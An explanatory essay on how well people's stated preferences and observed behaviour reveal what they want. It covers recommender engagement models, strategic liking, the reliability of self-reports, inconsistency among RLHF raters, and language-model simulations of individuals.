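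If Alice tells the observer "I want the money", her statement is also an action, so the same theorem applies to it. A perverse agent would say the same thing while wanting the opposite. A declaration helps only if the observer assumes that people mostly mean what they say. Most people would accept that assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, so even a sincere statement isn't final.

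### Two selves and one session length

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people go wrong in one particular way, and calculate what follows. They start with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host must decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl.

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self, which reacts to the item just seen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. They count the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. They also assume that the platform wants its users to be happy but can see only how long they stay.

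A session has two phases. In the first, the user is getting something out of it. Each item is worth $\bar{v}$ on average and costs her $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item there is a probability $q$ that she still wants more, so this phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average. Then she has had enough, but she may not stop. Each item has a probability $p$, its "moreishness", of drawing her on to the next before the reflective self can step in. The second phase lasts $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and every one of them costs her $W$ and gives her nothing. Her expected session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are therefore

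$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $S$ would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app, and both quantities are zero. The table compares four invented feeds, with $W$ set to 1.

| Feed | Value per item ($\bar{v}$) | Chance of still wanting more ($q$) | Moreishness ($p$) | Items per session ($T$) | Net benefit ($S$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
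| Original | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Absorbing | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Moreish | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |

Each of the three new feeds lengthens the session from two items to five. A platform that measured only engagement would rate them equally successful, but the absorbing feed more than doubles the user's benefit, while the moreish one removes three-quarters of it. The padded feed harms the user even when the impulsive self plays no part. It is like a long series of instructional videos that could have been one short video.

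If the platform makes the moreish feed slightly more moreish, raising $p$ to 0.8, the session grows to six items and the user's benefit drops to zero. If $p$ rises any further, she stays away. The platform would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who go "cold turkey" and delete their accounts, often after being among the heaviest users.

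But moreishness isn't always harmful. Suppose gripping items are also more enjoyable, so each is worth $3 + 2p$. Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.5 then increases the user's benefit from 4 to 5, because the better items more than make up for the one she didn't mean to watch. A blanket rule against gripping content would have left her worse off.

To tell these feeds apart, the platform could ask people how much they had meant to watch. Users of the moreish feed would say two items when they had watched five, while users of the other feeds would report no such gap. Asking about satisfaction after each session would distinguish the absorbing feed from the padded one, which the first question wouldn't do. The platform could also compare satisfaction with session length. As sessions get longer, satisfaction eventually falls when $p$ is larger than $q$, as in the moreish feed, and eventually rises when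 $q$ is larger.

Behaviour provides some of the useful evidence. If sessions are getting longer while fewer people open the app, the feed is probably moreish. A reminder to take a break is another test. People who still want to watch will carry on, but those kept there only by their impulsive self will tend to leave. Behaviour can therefore show more than session lengths do, as long as the designer knows what to look for and has decided which self to serve. That decision is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Someone who thinks a lazy evening of videos is as genuine a preference as a resolution to read more would judge the same data differently.

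Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small number of survey answers to find out whether longer sessions are good or bad for a given kind of content, and then using the plentiful behavioural data accordingly. The answers would help to choose the target, but behaviour would remain the main input because surveys are too expensive and rare to guide every decision. The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that users correctly foresee how much they will benefit from a visit and that their tastes never change, so it leaves out habit and the possibility that a feed alters what people like. Only field experiments can show how far real feeds depart from what users say they want.

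### Behaviour as a message

The users in that model act as though nobody were recording what they do. Real users often know that a "like" will affect what they see next, and may press the button for that reason. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player to find out whether people do this. The 657 participants in the final sample each listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose the songs at random, so nothing a participant did could affect which song came next.

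Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and told a third nothing about how it worked. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average and the second only 6.4, although the software treated both groups identically. Separately, half of all participants had learned at the start that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. Compared with the rest, they gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to train the algorithm faster.

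Participants in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, which might account for some of this. Cen and colleagues point out that the listening-time group gave three fewer likes and dislikes than the group told nothing, though its instructions didn't mention likes. This only partly answers the objection, since people told that listening time counts may reasonably conclude that likes count for less. The effect of promising recommendations is harder to explain this way, because each participant saw only one version of the study's purpose and had no hint of which actions mattered. The evidence on listening time was weaker. Participants told that it counted varied it more from song to song, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

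Cen and colleagues also asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions and found that, on average, 47% of participants clearly do so. This is only a rough estimate, because the standard deviation between sessions was 19 percentage points. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others withhold a like from a song they enjoy so that the service won't flood them with similar ones, or use private browsing so that a passing interest isn't recorded. One leaves YouTube videos playing in an empty room, some liked and some not, to avoid being pigeonholed. Hu and colleagues' formula would count every one of those videos as a preference, and the ones that played to the end as strong evidence.

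This makes even a simple comparison of two algorithms risky. If users press "like" more often after an update, the company may conclude that they prefer the new recommendations, when they actually like them less and are trying to change what the algorithm shows them.

People sometimes use their behaviour to influence other people's feeds rather than their own. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, a 2025 paper, surveyed 100 people and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided doing so, to influence what others saw.

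*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes earlier research on TikTok users who followed certain people and shared their videos partly to resist the suppression of marginalised groups. Someone who shares a video for that reason wants the public to see it, but may not want to watch more like it.

Platforms also prompt behaviour, and their recommender systems can then wrongly treat the response as a preference. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment with a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The recommender learned from users' responses, and engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. The study suggests that such interventions could be used to uncover people's real interests, and this campaign may have done so. Higher engagement can't confirm that, for the same reason that five items per session couldn't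 be used to identify which feed was better.

It takes effort for users to signal what they want through their behaviour, and *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how much. In its model, users have a reflective self and an impulsive self, and they try to steer the algorithm. In one example, a listener wants calm music for work but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The reflective self decides whether to accept a recommendation, and the impulsive self decides how long to keep listening.

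Suppose the singer holds the listener's attention for ten minutes at a time and calm music holds it for four. If the listener always accepts the calm music, an algorithm that maximises listening time will do better with the singer unless she accepts the singer less than four times in ten. She must therefore refuse the singer more than six times in ten, and each time she misses music she would have enjoyed. Shirali proves that this strategy benefits only users who look far enough ahead. The others end up adapting to the algorithm's objective. Users need considerably less foresight if the app adds a button that only registers strong disinterest, even though pressing it is a small nuisance. A listener can then object to the singer with one click, without turning the music off.

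## How reliable are people's statements about what they want?

A listener who clicks "not interested" is making a statement about what she wants, and it helps her only if it is trustworthy. Psychologists call a statement reliable if the person would give the same answer again, and valid if the answer matches other evidence, such as what the person later buys, does or enjoys. If a man has told people for ten years that he loves poetry but hasn't opened a poetry book in that time, his answer is reliable but may not be valid. Valid but unreliable answers are rarer, because an answer that changes from week to week can't closely match anything that stays the same.

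In 2009 Xavier Amatriain, Josep Pujol and Nuria Oliver tested the reliability of film ratings by having 118 people rate the same 100 films three times, from one star to five. At least a day passed between the first two rounds, and at least 15 days between the last two. The root-mean-square difference between rounds, an average that gives extra weight to large disagreements, ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 of a star. Someone who changed half their ratings by one star and repeated the other half would have a difference of 0.71. Ratings at the ends of the scale were more consistent than those near the middle. A recommender that learns from two-star and three-star ratings is therefore learning partly from random variation, which limits its accuracy.

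### When the answer costs nothing

Suppose Ana says, without having to pay anything, that she would spend $30 a year on a version of her film service without the tearful contests. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, define hypothetical bias as the difference between what people say they would pay and what they would actually pay. Economists worry about this bias because they use surveys to value things that nobody sells, such as a clean lake.

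Many of them believed that people overstate such values by a factor of two or three. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) tested this in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, using 28 studies that had obtained hypothetical and real amounts by the same method. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of hypothetical to real amounts was only 1.35, which would reduce Ana's $30 to about $22. Later reviews found more bias. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* used 462 observations from 87 studies and found that people overstated by a factor of two. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* covered 159 comparisons in 50 papers and found that hypothetical amounts were 3.2 times higher on average.

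The reviews covered different studies, but part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of average. Murphy and colleagues' ratios were heavily skewed by a few very large ones. If five studies found ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5 and 10, the median would be 1.35 and the mean about 3. Most answers would be moderately inflated and a few extremely inflated, so a correction based on the mean would reduce the typical answer far too much.

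People who overstate how much they would pay can still rank their preferences correctly. If Ana overstates every amount by the same factor, a service can still learn that she cares more about avoiding tearful endings than about picture quality, though it can't use her figures to set a price. But people may not overstate every amount equally. Murphy and colleagues found weak evidence that the bias is larger for public goods, where people can show support for a cause by naming a high figure they won't have to pay.

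The bias also depends on how the researcher asks. Murphy and colleagues found less of it when people chose between options. Other remedies include warning people about the bias before they answer, known as "cheap talk", and discounting the answers of people who say they aren't sure. A spending limit that lets an agent buy things does more to reduce the bias, since the money is real. But the limit shows only what the user will tolerate, and many people would set it above what they hope to pay.

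### Meaning it and doing it

People can also be sincere and still not follow through. McDermott (2016) cites a seemingly strong average correlation of .53 between intentions and behaviour in surveys, which means that differences in intention account for 28% of the differences in behaviour. But the correlation doesn't show what would happen if someone who doesn't run formed an intention to run, because people who already run three times a week also tend to say that they intend to.

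Webb and Sheeran (2006) collected 47 experimental tests in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* In each test, researchers randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then compared their later behaviour with a control group's. The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but changed behaviour by only 0.36. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group, but scored higher on behaviour than only about 64%.

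Anyone using stated intentions as forecasts should therefore discount them heavily. The result is much weaker evidence about whether people want what they say they want. A woman who intends to go running may stay at home because of rain or a late meeting, and be annoyed with herself afterwards. If she had asked an assistant to keep her mornings free, missing a run on Tuesday would be no reason for it to start booking meetings at seven. Similarly, a viewer may ask for one episode before bed because she expects to watch three and wants help stopping. Watching three would contradict her request, but it wouldn't show that she didn't want that help.

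### What people don't know about themselves

In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost all denied that it could have affected them when the researchers asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people can't observe the process that produces their choices, so they often explain them with a plausible theory, much as an onlooker would.

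Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further in 2005, describing an effect they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in some trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and many went on to give reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Hall and Johansson later repeated the trick at a supermarket tasting stand, where shoppers noticed about a third of the swaps between jams or teas they had just compared.

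These results suggest that people's choices deserve more trust than their explanations. They don't mean that Ana would fail to notice a war film in place of her baking contest, because comparing two strangers' faces for a few seconds is an unfamiliar task with nothing at stake. But doubts about explanations are a problem for written profiles, which need explanations to be useful. A service can apply "I like slow crime dramas" to hundreds of series, and "I liked that series" to only one, but the broader statement is accurate only if the slowness was what the viewer liked.

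People are also poor at estimating how much they do things. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) gathered studies that compared people's own accounts of their phone, internet or social media use with electronic logs. Across 66 comparisons with a combined sample of 52,007, the two correlated at .38. Someone who reported more use than another person usually did use more, but there were many exceptions. Questionnaires about "problematic" use correlated with the logs at only .25.

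Group averages were no more accurate. The average estimate fell within 5% of the logged average in only three of 49 comparisons. The other 46 split evenly between overestimates and underestimates, so researchers can't correct the answers by subtracting a standard amount. Some of the errors may be in the logs, which can record an app running in the background as active use. But Parry and colleagues give good reasons to suspect that people misremember their use. People check their phones in many short bursts, often while doing something else, and these checks are hard to count afterwards.

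These participants were all reporting their behaviour, not their preferences. Someone who thinks she spends an hour a day on a video app when she spends two is wrong about her behaviour, but she may be right that she wants to spend less. It makes sense to use the log to measure how much time she spends and to rely on her for what she wants. A profile entry such as "I rarely watch television" mixes behaviour with preference, and a service that has a log should not treat the entry as a measurement.

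### Answers made up on the spot

So far the examples have assumed that people have a preference and report it badly. Sometimes there is no settled preference to report. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in 1971 with pairs of gambles such as these:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
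| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

When people choose between a safe gamble and a long shot, many take the safe gamble. But when they name the lowest price at which they would sell each one, they tend to ask more for the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe gamble. The usual explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the amounts of money, while a choice gives more weight to the odds. If the students had been reporting values they already held, they should have ranked the gambles the same way both times.

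Psychologists call a preference constructed when the person forms it while answering. Wording can also affect what people choose. A treatment with a 90% survival rate attracts different choices from one with a 10% death rate, although the two descriptions mean the same thing. Constructed preferences still contain some information. A student who takes the safe gamble does care about the odds, but not enough to decide every question on that basis.

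The least reliable statements are non-attitudes, answers from people who have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse described them in 1964, after finding that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related, and on some issues were close to random. People may answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding "don't know" as an option can change a survey's results substantially.

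Both problems affect the training of AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a language model's responses, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the second model predicts people will judge favourably. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers have worked hard on combining these judgements but have done very little to check whether they are preferences at all.

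They propose four checks. Researchers can ask the same question again later, ask it in different words, change the order of the options, or ask several questions about the same value. Someone with a settled preference should give consistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues tried the first check on PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses. They found 683 pairs in which one person had rated nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of those pairs, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of the 136, the exchanges were exactly the same. They sorted these into four types:

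| Type of answer | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement error | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
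| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political judgement scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

We can't tell from the 44 cases how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues chose cases with inconsistent scores. The sorting also depended largely on the content being rated. Inconsistent scores for a greeting counted as non-attitudes because a greeting gives people nothing to have a view about, while inconsistent scores for a controversial answer mostly counted as constructed. This is a reasonable guess about what the raters were thinking, not an observation of it. It also matters little to a developer if people have no firm view on a greeting.

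The second check, on wording, is more worrying because it concerns safety. In PluriHarms, a collection of harm ratings for various requests, 100 people had rated pairs of requests that meant the same thing. A person's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

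The less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the inconsistency biases results in one direction and won't cancel out in a large sample. Part of the pattern could arise because raters who score almost everything above 90 have little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better model.

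Consistency checks can't detect when people use the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both could still answer consistently. A portable profile would have the same problem with an entry like "be direct with me", which one assistant might read as a request for short answers and another as permission to criticise.

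### Ideals that nearly everyone shares

A system may learn very little even from a settled preference. Dating services, for example, ask people to describe their ideal partner. *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such ideals predict how people feel about someone they know. The 10,358 participants from 43 countries rated how desirable they found each of 35 traits. They then rated their current partner on the same traits or, if single, the person they would most like to be with. Finally, they answered six questions about how strongly they felt about that person.

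People had stronger feelings for partners who more closely matched their ideal, with an effect of .37 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. That figure is misleading because nearly everyone wants an honest and considerate partner, and people in love tend to describe their partners that way. When Eastwick and colleagues subtracted the average answers, leaving only what was distinctive about each person's ideal, the effect fell to .19. It fell to .11 when they also accounted for how well the partner matched what people in general want.

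People who said they cared a lot about a trait responded to it only slightly more than everyone else. For a typical trait, partners who scored one standard deviation higher got evaluations that were 0.27 standard deviations higher. Among participants who had rated the trait as one standard deviation more desirable than average, the figure was about 0.31. The largest difference, 0.13, was for religiousness, on which people disagree far more than they do about honesty.

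These results might reflect people adjusting their ideals to fit the partner they already have. To test this, the researchers followed a separate American sample. In that sample, 189 people described their ideal while single and had found a partner about three and a half months later. The corrected effect for them was .24, so ideals formed in advance had some predictive value. For the 687 who stayed single, the effect was close to zero.

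Participants as a group also had a fair idea of what matters. The traits they called important were mostly the ones that went with stronger feelings, with some exceptions. Being "a good lover" had the strongest link to people's feelings but came only 12th among their stated ideals. (The evidence on both sides came from questionnaires, since participants described their own partners.)

A statement is therefore most useful when it distinguishes one person from another. If Ana writes that she likes well-made programmes with good acting, she is almost certainly telling the truth, but a film service will learn nothing from it. Her dislike of baking contests that end in tears is more informative because most fans of the genre don't share it. The gap between .04 for an average trait and .19 for the whole set suggests that a system should use the whole profile rather than rely on one line of it.

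### Questionnaires against behavioural tasks

Measures of behaviour have to meet the same standards as people's statements, and in the psychology of risk they have often done worse. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin a full day of tests, with 39 measures of willingness to take risks. Some measures were questions about attitudes, such as "Are you generally a risk-taking person or do you try to avoid risks?" Others asked how often people smoked, drank or gambled. The rest were behavioural tasks, mostly for real money. In one, participants pumped up a balloon on a screen, and each pump could either increase their winnings or burst the balloon.

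When 109 of the participants repeated the tests six months later, their old and new results correlated at .68 on average for the questions about attitudes and .46 for the tasks. For a general score that Frey and colleagues calculated from what the measures had in common, the correlation was .85, and that score drew almost entirely on people's own reports. Economists who distrust questionnaires would expect the tasks to give the better measure, because people's answers to questions have no consequences for them.

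The tasks also had poor validity. Their average correlation with one another was .08, compared with .20 among the attitude questions. Their average correlation with risky activities such as smoking and drinking was .03, compared with .13 for the attitude questions. Both correlations are weak, and the comparison favours the attitude questions because the risky activities were self-reported too. Reports from other people provide a more independent test. Frey and colleagues cite a review of research on impulsivity in which people's descriptions of themselves correlated at about .5 with descriptions by people who knew them, while the correlation for behavioural tasks was only about .1.

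*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with data from 579,114 people. It estimated reliability at .61 for questions about attitudes, .60 for questions about how often people did risky things, and .25 for behavioural tasks.

Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, offer two explanations. One is statistical. A measure's reliability depends on how much people really differ, compared with the random error in the results:

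$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{error variance}}$$

Psychologists designed many tasks to produce the same effect in everybody, so a task can be excellent for showing that an effect exists but nearly useless for telling people apart. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears, and nearly everyone is slower when the word "green" appears in red. Suppose the true delay varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, and the random error has a standard deviation of 20. The reliability is then 100/(100 + 400), or .2. If the true delays had a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, the reliability would be .8.

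Low reliability also limits how well two measures can agree:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_x \times \text{reliability}_y}$$

The square root of the product of Frey and colleagues' average reliabilities, .68 and .46, is .56. That is the strongest correlation that could be expected even if the questions and the tasks measured exactly the same thing. The average correlation they found was .06, so measurement error can account for only a small part of the gap. Bagaïni and colleagues similarly found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

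Dang and colleagues' other explanation is that questionnaires and tasks measure different things. A task records what someone does in an unusual, tightly controlled situation, often while trying their hardest. On a questionnaire, people report how they usually behave and can draw on years of experience. The paper's example is people with manipulative or callous personalities, who do as well as others on tests of empathy but describe themselves as unsympathetic. They are able to empathise but not inclined to, and only the questionnaire measures the inclination.

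Frey and colleagues suggest that people construct a preference from each task's layout and instructions rather than revealing one they already had, which would explain why the results of different tasks agree so poorly. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same weakness in people's answers. Observing what people choose from a screen of options doesn't avoid the problem, because the way the screen presents those options can also shape their preferences.

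Frey and colleagues' results are a good reason not to read much into a single skipped song or one late night of videos, but they don't show that a short questionnaire would be more reliable than a long record of someone's behaviour. The balloon task takes minutes in a laboratory, while a film service can average over months of viewing at home.

The best description of a person may also come from someone else. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* reports that questionnaires predicted pupils' behaviour and results better than a task did in French schools in low-income areas. It also reports that teachers' answers were the best predictor, although researchers had expected them to be the worst measure.

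### Which statements hold up

People give some of their steadiest answers to concrete questions about distinct habits. Among questions about how often people took risks, Bagaïni and colleagues estimated reliability at .91 for smoking but only .18 for ethical risks. People can easily tell whether they smoke, but they have to decide for themselves what counts as a questionable act, and may decide differently next year. In a profile, "No meat" is likely to stay accurate longer than "I try to eat ethically", though the second may matter more to the person who wrote it.

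People should also describe their preferences more reliably when they have experience of the choice. Someone who has stayed in dozens of hotels already knows whether street noise keeps her awake, and doesn't need to work it out from the wording of a form. Most of the students Lichtenstein and Slovic asked to price gambles had probably had little practice at it. People also have a reason to think before answering when the answer has real consequences, and they will soon find out whether they were wrong if an AI agent spends their money based on it.

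Recent statements are also safer, because the people who made them have had less time to change. Bagaïni and colleagues found that the agreement between people's earlier and later answers about risk fell substantially as the interval grew, so a profile should record when the user wrote each entry. Better memory of recent behaviour does not explain the advantage. *Systematic comparative validation of self-report measures of sedentary time against an objective measure of postural sitting (activPAL)* compared 21 kinds of self-report with a posture sensor and found correlations from .02 to .36. Asking about the previous day worked no better than asking about the previous week.

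Firm exclusions, such as "no war films", have several of these strengths. They are usually concrete, and they resemble the one-star ratings that Amatriain's participants repeated more consistently than their lukewarm ones. Ana doesn't have to know why she dislikes something or how it compares with 17,000 other programmes, and she doesn't need willpower because the service applies the exclusion for her. However, none of these experiments tested standing exclusions directly. An exclusion can also outlast Ana's tastes, because a service that follows it will never show her the film that would have made her reconsider.

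## Which predicts a person better, what they say or what they do?

Suppose Ana no longer dislikes war films but hasn't lifted her ban on them. The ban would still predict what she says when asked about war films, but not how much she would enjoy one. Whether statements or behaviour predict better therefore depends on what researchers are trying to predict, such as a later choice, a rating or a survey answer.

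The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in 1977 that attitudes predict behaviour well only when the two match in action, object, setting and time. Ana's statement "I love documentaries" is a poor match for what she will play on Friday evening with her father beside her. Her viewing last Friday is a much closer match, and the service already has a record of it without asking her. Past behaviour therefore has an advantage whenever the aim is to predict more of the same behaviour, as when Hu and colleagues used four weeks of television viewing to predict the fifth.

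### Why Netflix gave up its stars

Netflix once based its recommendations largely on subscribers' stated opinions, which they gave by rating films from one to five stars. In 2006 the company offered $1 million to anyone who could predict those ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. A team won the prize in 2009, but Netflix never used the complete winning system. It said in 2012 that the extra accuracy hadn't seemed worth the engineering work.

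By then Netflix was moving from posting DVDs to streaming. It couldn't see what customers did with a DVD, so it had relied on them to say whether they liked it. With streaming, it could see what they started, finished and abandoned. In 2017 it replaced star ratings with a thumbs up or down. Todd Yellin, then a Netflix executive, had pointed out that a subscriber might give five stars to a serious documentary and three to an Adam Sandler comedy, yet watch the comedy far more often.

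That subscriber's stars may accurately record which film they think is better, but Netflix wanted to know which one they would play. Ratings also varied randomly, as they did among Amatriain's participants. Netflix kept asking people what they thought, though. In its tests, thumbs drew 200% more ratings than stars had, and its newer ranking system still learns from them.

### A paragraph about films, or five titles

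A new subscriber has no viewing history, so a service has to ask what they like. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (Sanner, Balog and colleagues, 2023) compared asking for a written description with asking for example films. In the study, 153 people wrote a short paragraph about the films they liked and named five examples, then did the same for films they disliked. Each person also rated 40 films from one to five. They hadn't seen most of these films and judged those from a picture and a short plot summary.

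A version of PaLM, an early Google language model, ranked the films using the paragraph, the five titles or both. Conventional recommenders used only the titles. The score measures how near the top a ranking puts the films that the person rated highest, with 1 for a perfect order. These are the results for unseen films:

| Basis for the ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.511 |
| Popularity | 0.534 |
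| Five liked titles, best conventional recommender | 0.577 |
| Five liked titles, language model | 0.572 |
| Paragraph, language model | 0.571 |
| Both, language model | 0.570 |

The margins of error were nearly 0.04, too large to distinguish the last four rows from one another. People were quicker to write the paragraph, though, typically taking 67 seconds, compared with 174 seconds to name five films.

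This is good evidence for asking new users to describe their tastes, but it doesn't show that a paragraph can match months of viewing. Naming five favourite films is also a statement, and the comparison didn't include anyone's actual viewing. Using ratings for unseen films as the target also favoured statements, because those ratings record what someone expects to enjoy.

Adding people's dislikes made no meaningful difference, and rankings based on dislikes alone did no better than ranking by popularity. That is a drawback for a note like Ana's, which consists mostly of exclusions.

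### Two hours with an interviewer

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a much longer statement predicts a person. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played five economic games for real money. In one of these, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to give to someone else.

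The researchers gave a language model information about one participant at a time and told it to respond as that person. They withheld the answers it had to predict and removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The paper's current version uses Claude Opus 5.5.

| Information about the person | Survey answers predicted correctly | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
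| None: the sample's commonest answer or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographics, such as age and political party | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| A short paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own responses two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The last row matters because a simulation can't be expected to match people's answers more closely than they match their own. An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was a percentage of participants' own consistency, not the share of answers the simulations got right. On the same scale, simulations based on interviews now score 69.4/79.5, or 87%. But giving everyone the most common answer, which requires no information about the individual, scores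 75%. Interviews closed about half the gap between that guess and people's own consistency, and interviews combined with survey answers closed two-thirds.

The paragraph participants wrote about themselves is the closest thing in the study to a profile that someone might write for an assistant, and it predicted their answers no better than demographics did. Participants described their background and personality, which may have had little to do with the questions. Sanner and colleagues' participants, by contrast, wrote about films and then rated films. A short self-description seems more useful when it covers the subject the system has to predict.

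People may not need to talk for two hours, either. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Bullet-point summaries scored 68.7%, so most of the benefit came from the content of the interviews rather than the way people spoke. The model still had to infer many answers, because the interviews stated the answer to only about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for working it out in about four in ten. If a participant mentioned studying full time, for example, the model could infer that they probably had no supervisor at work.

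In the games, the simulations were no closer to people's choices than the sample average was, however much the model knew about the person. People's own choices two weeks apart matched more closely. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal people's values without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. Some of the error also came from the model, which tended to play for the highest earnings whoever it was imitating. Training a smaller model on other participants' choices reduced the error to 0.24 with interviews and survey answers and 0.25 with demographics alone, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer. The interviews therefore added almost nothing with either model. No simulation received a person's record of spending or giving, so the study doesn't show how well such a record would have predicted their choices.

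### Digital twins that resemble everyone

In market research, a digital twin is a simulation of a particular customer that a company can question instead of the customer. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) supplied the data for many of them, with over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) then compared such twins with the people they represented in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or how likely they were to apply for a job. On average, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only about 0.20.

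Some digital twins look much better than this because of how researchers score them. A common accuracy measure takes the gap between the person's answer and the twin's, divides it by the range of the scale, and subtracts the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. Suppose three people answer 3, 4 and 5, and a program answers 4 for all of them. Its average accuracy is 0.89, although it doesn't distinguish between them. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this problem when models predicted people's answers to personality questionnaires from their writing. Average errors were often low because the predictions stayed close to what people in general would say. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

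*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) cites another discouraging result, that digital twins built from long surveys were no more accurate than simulations based on demographics. Park and colleagues, however, found a gain of nine percentage points from survey answers. Their use of interviews can't explain the better results, because surveys worked equally well in their study.

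The difference more likely comes from what the simulations had to predict. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, topics that participants had already discussed or answered related questions about. The twins had to predict reactions to specific articles, jobs and other new situations. Park and colleagues likewise got worse results when the target changed from opinions to choices in a game. They also used a newer model, which may account for some of the difference.

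Their simulations did at least distinguish individuals. A simulation given only demographics matched 61% of its subject's answers and 75% of a generic simulation's. One given the interview and survey answers matched 73% of its subject's answers and 64% of the generic simulation's.

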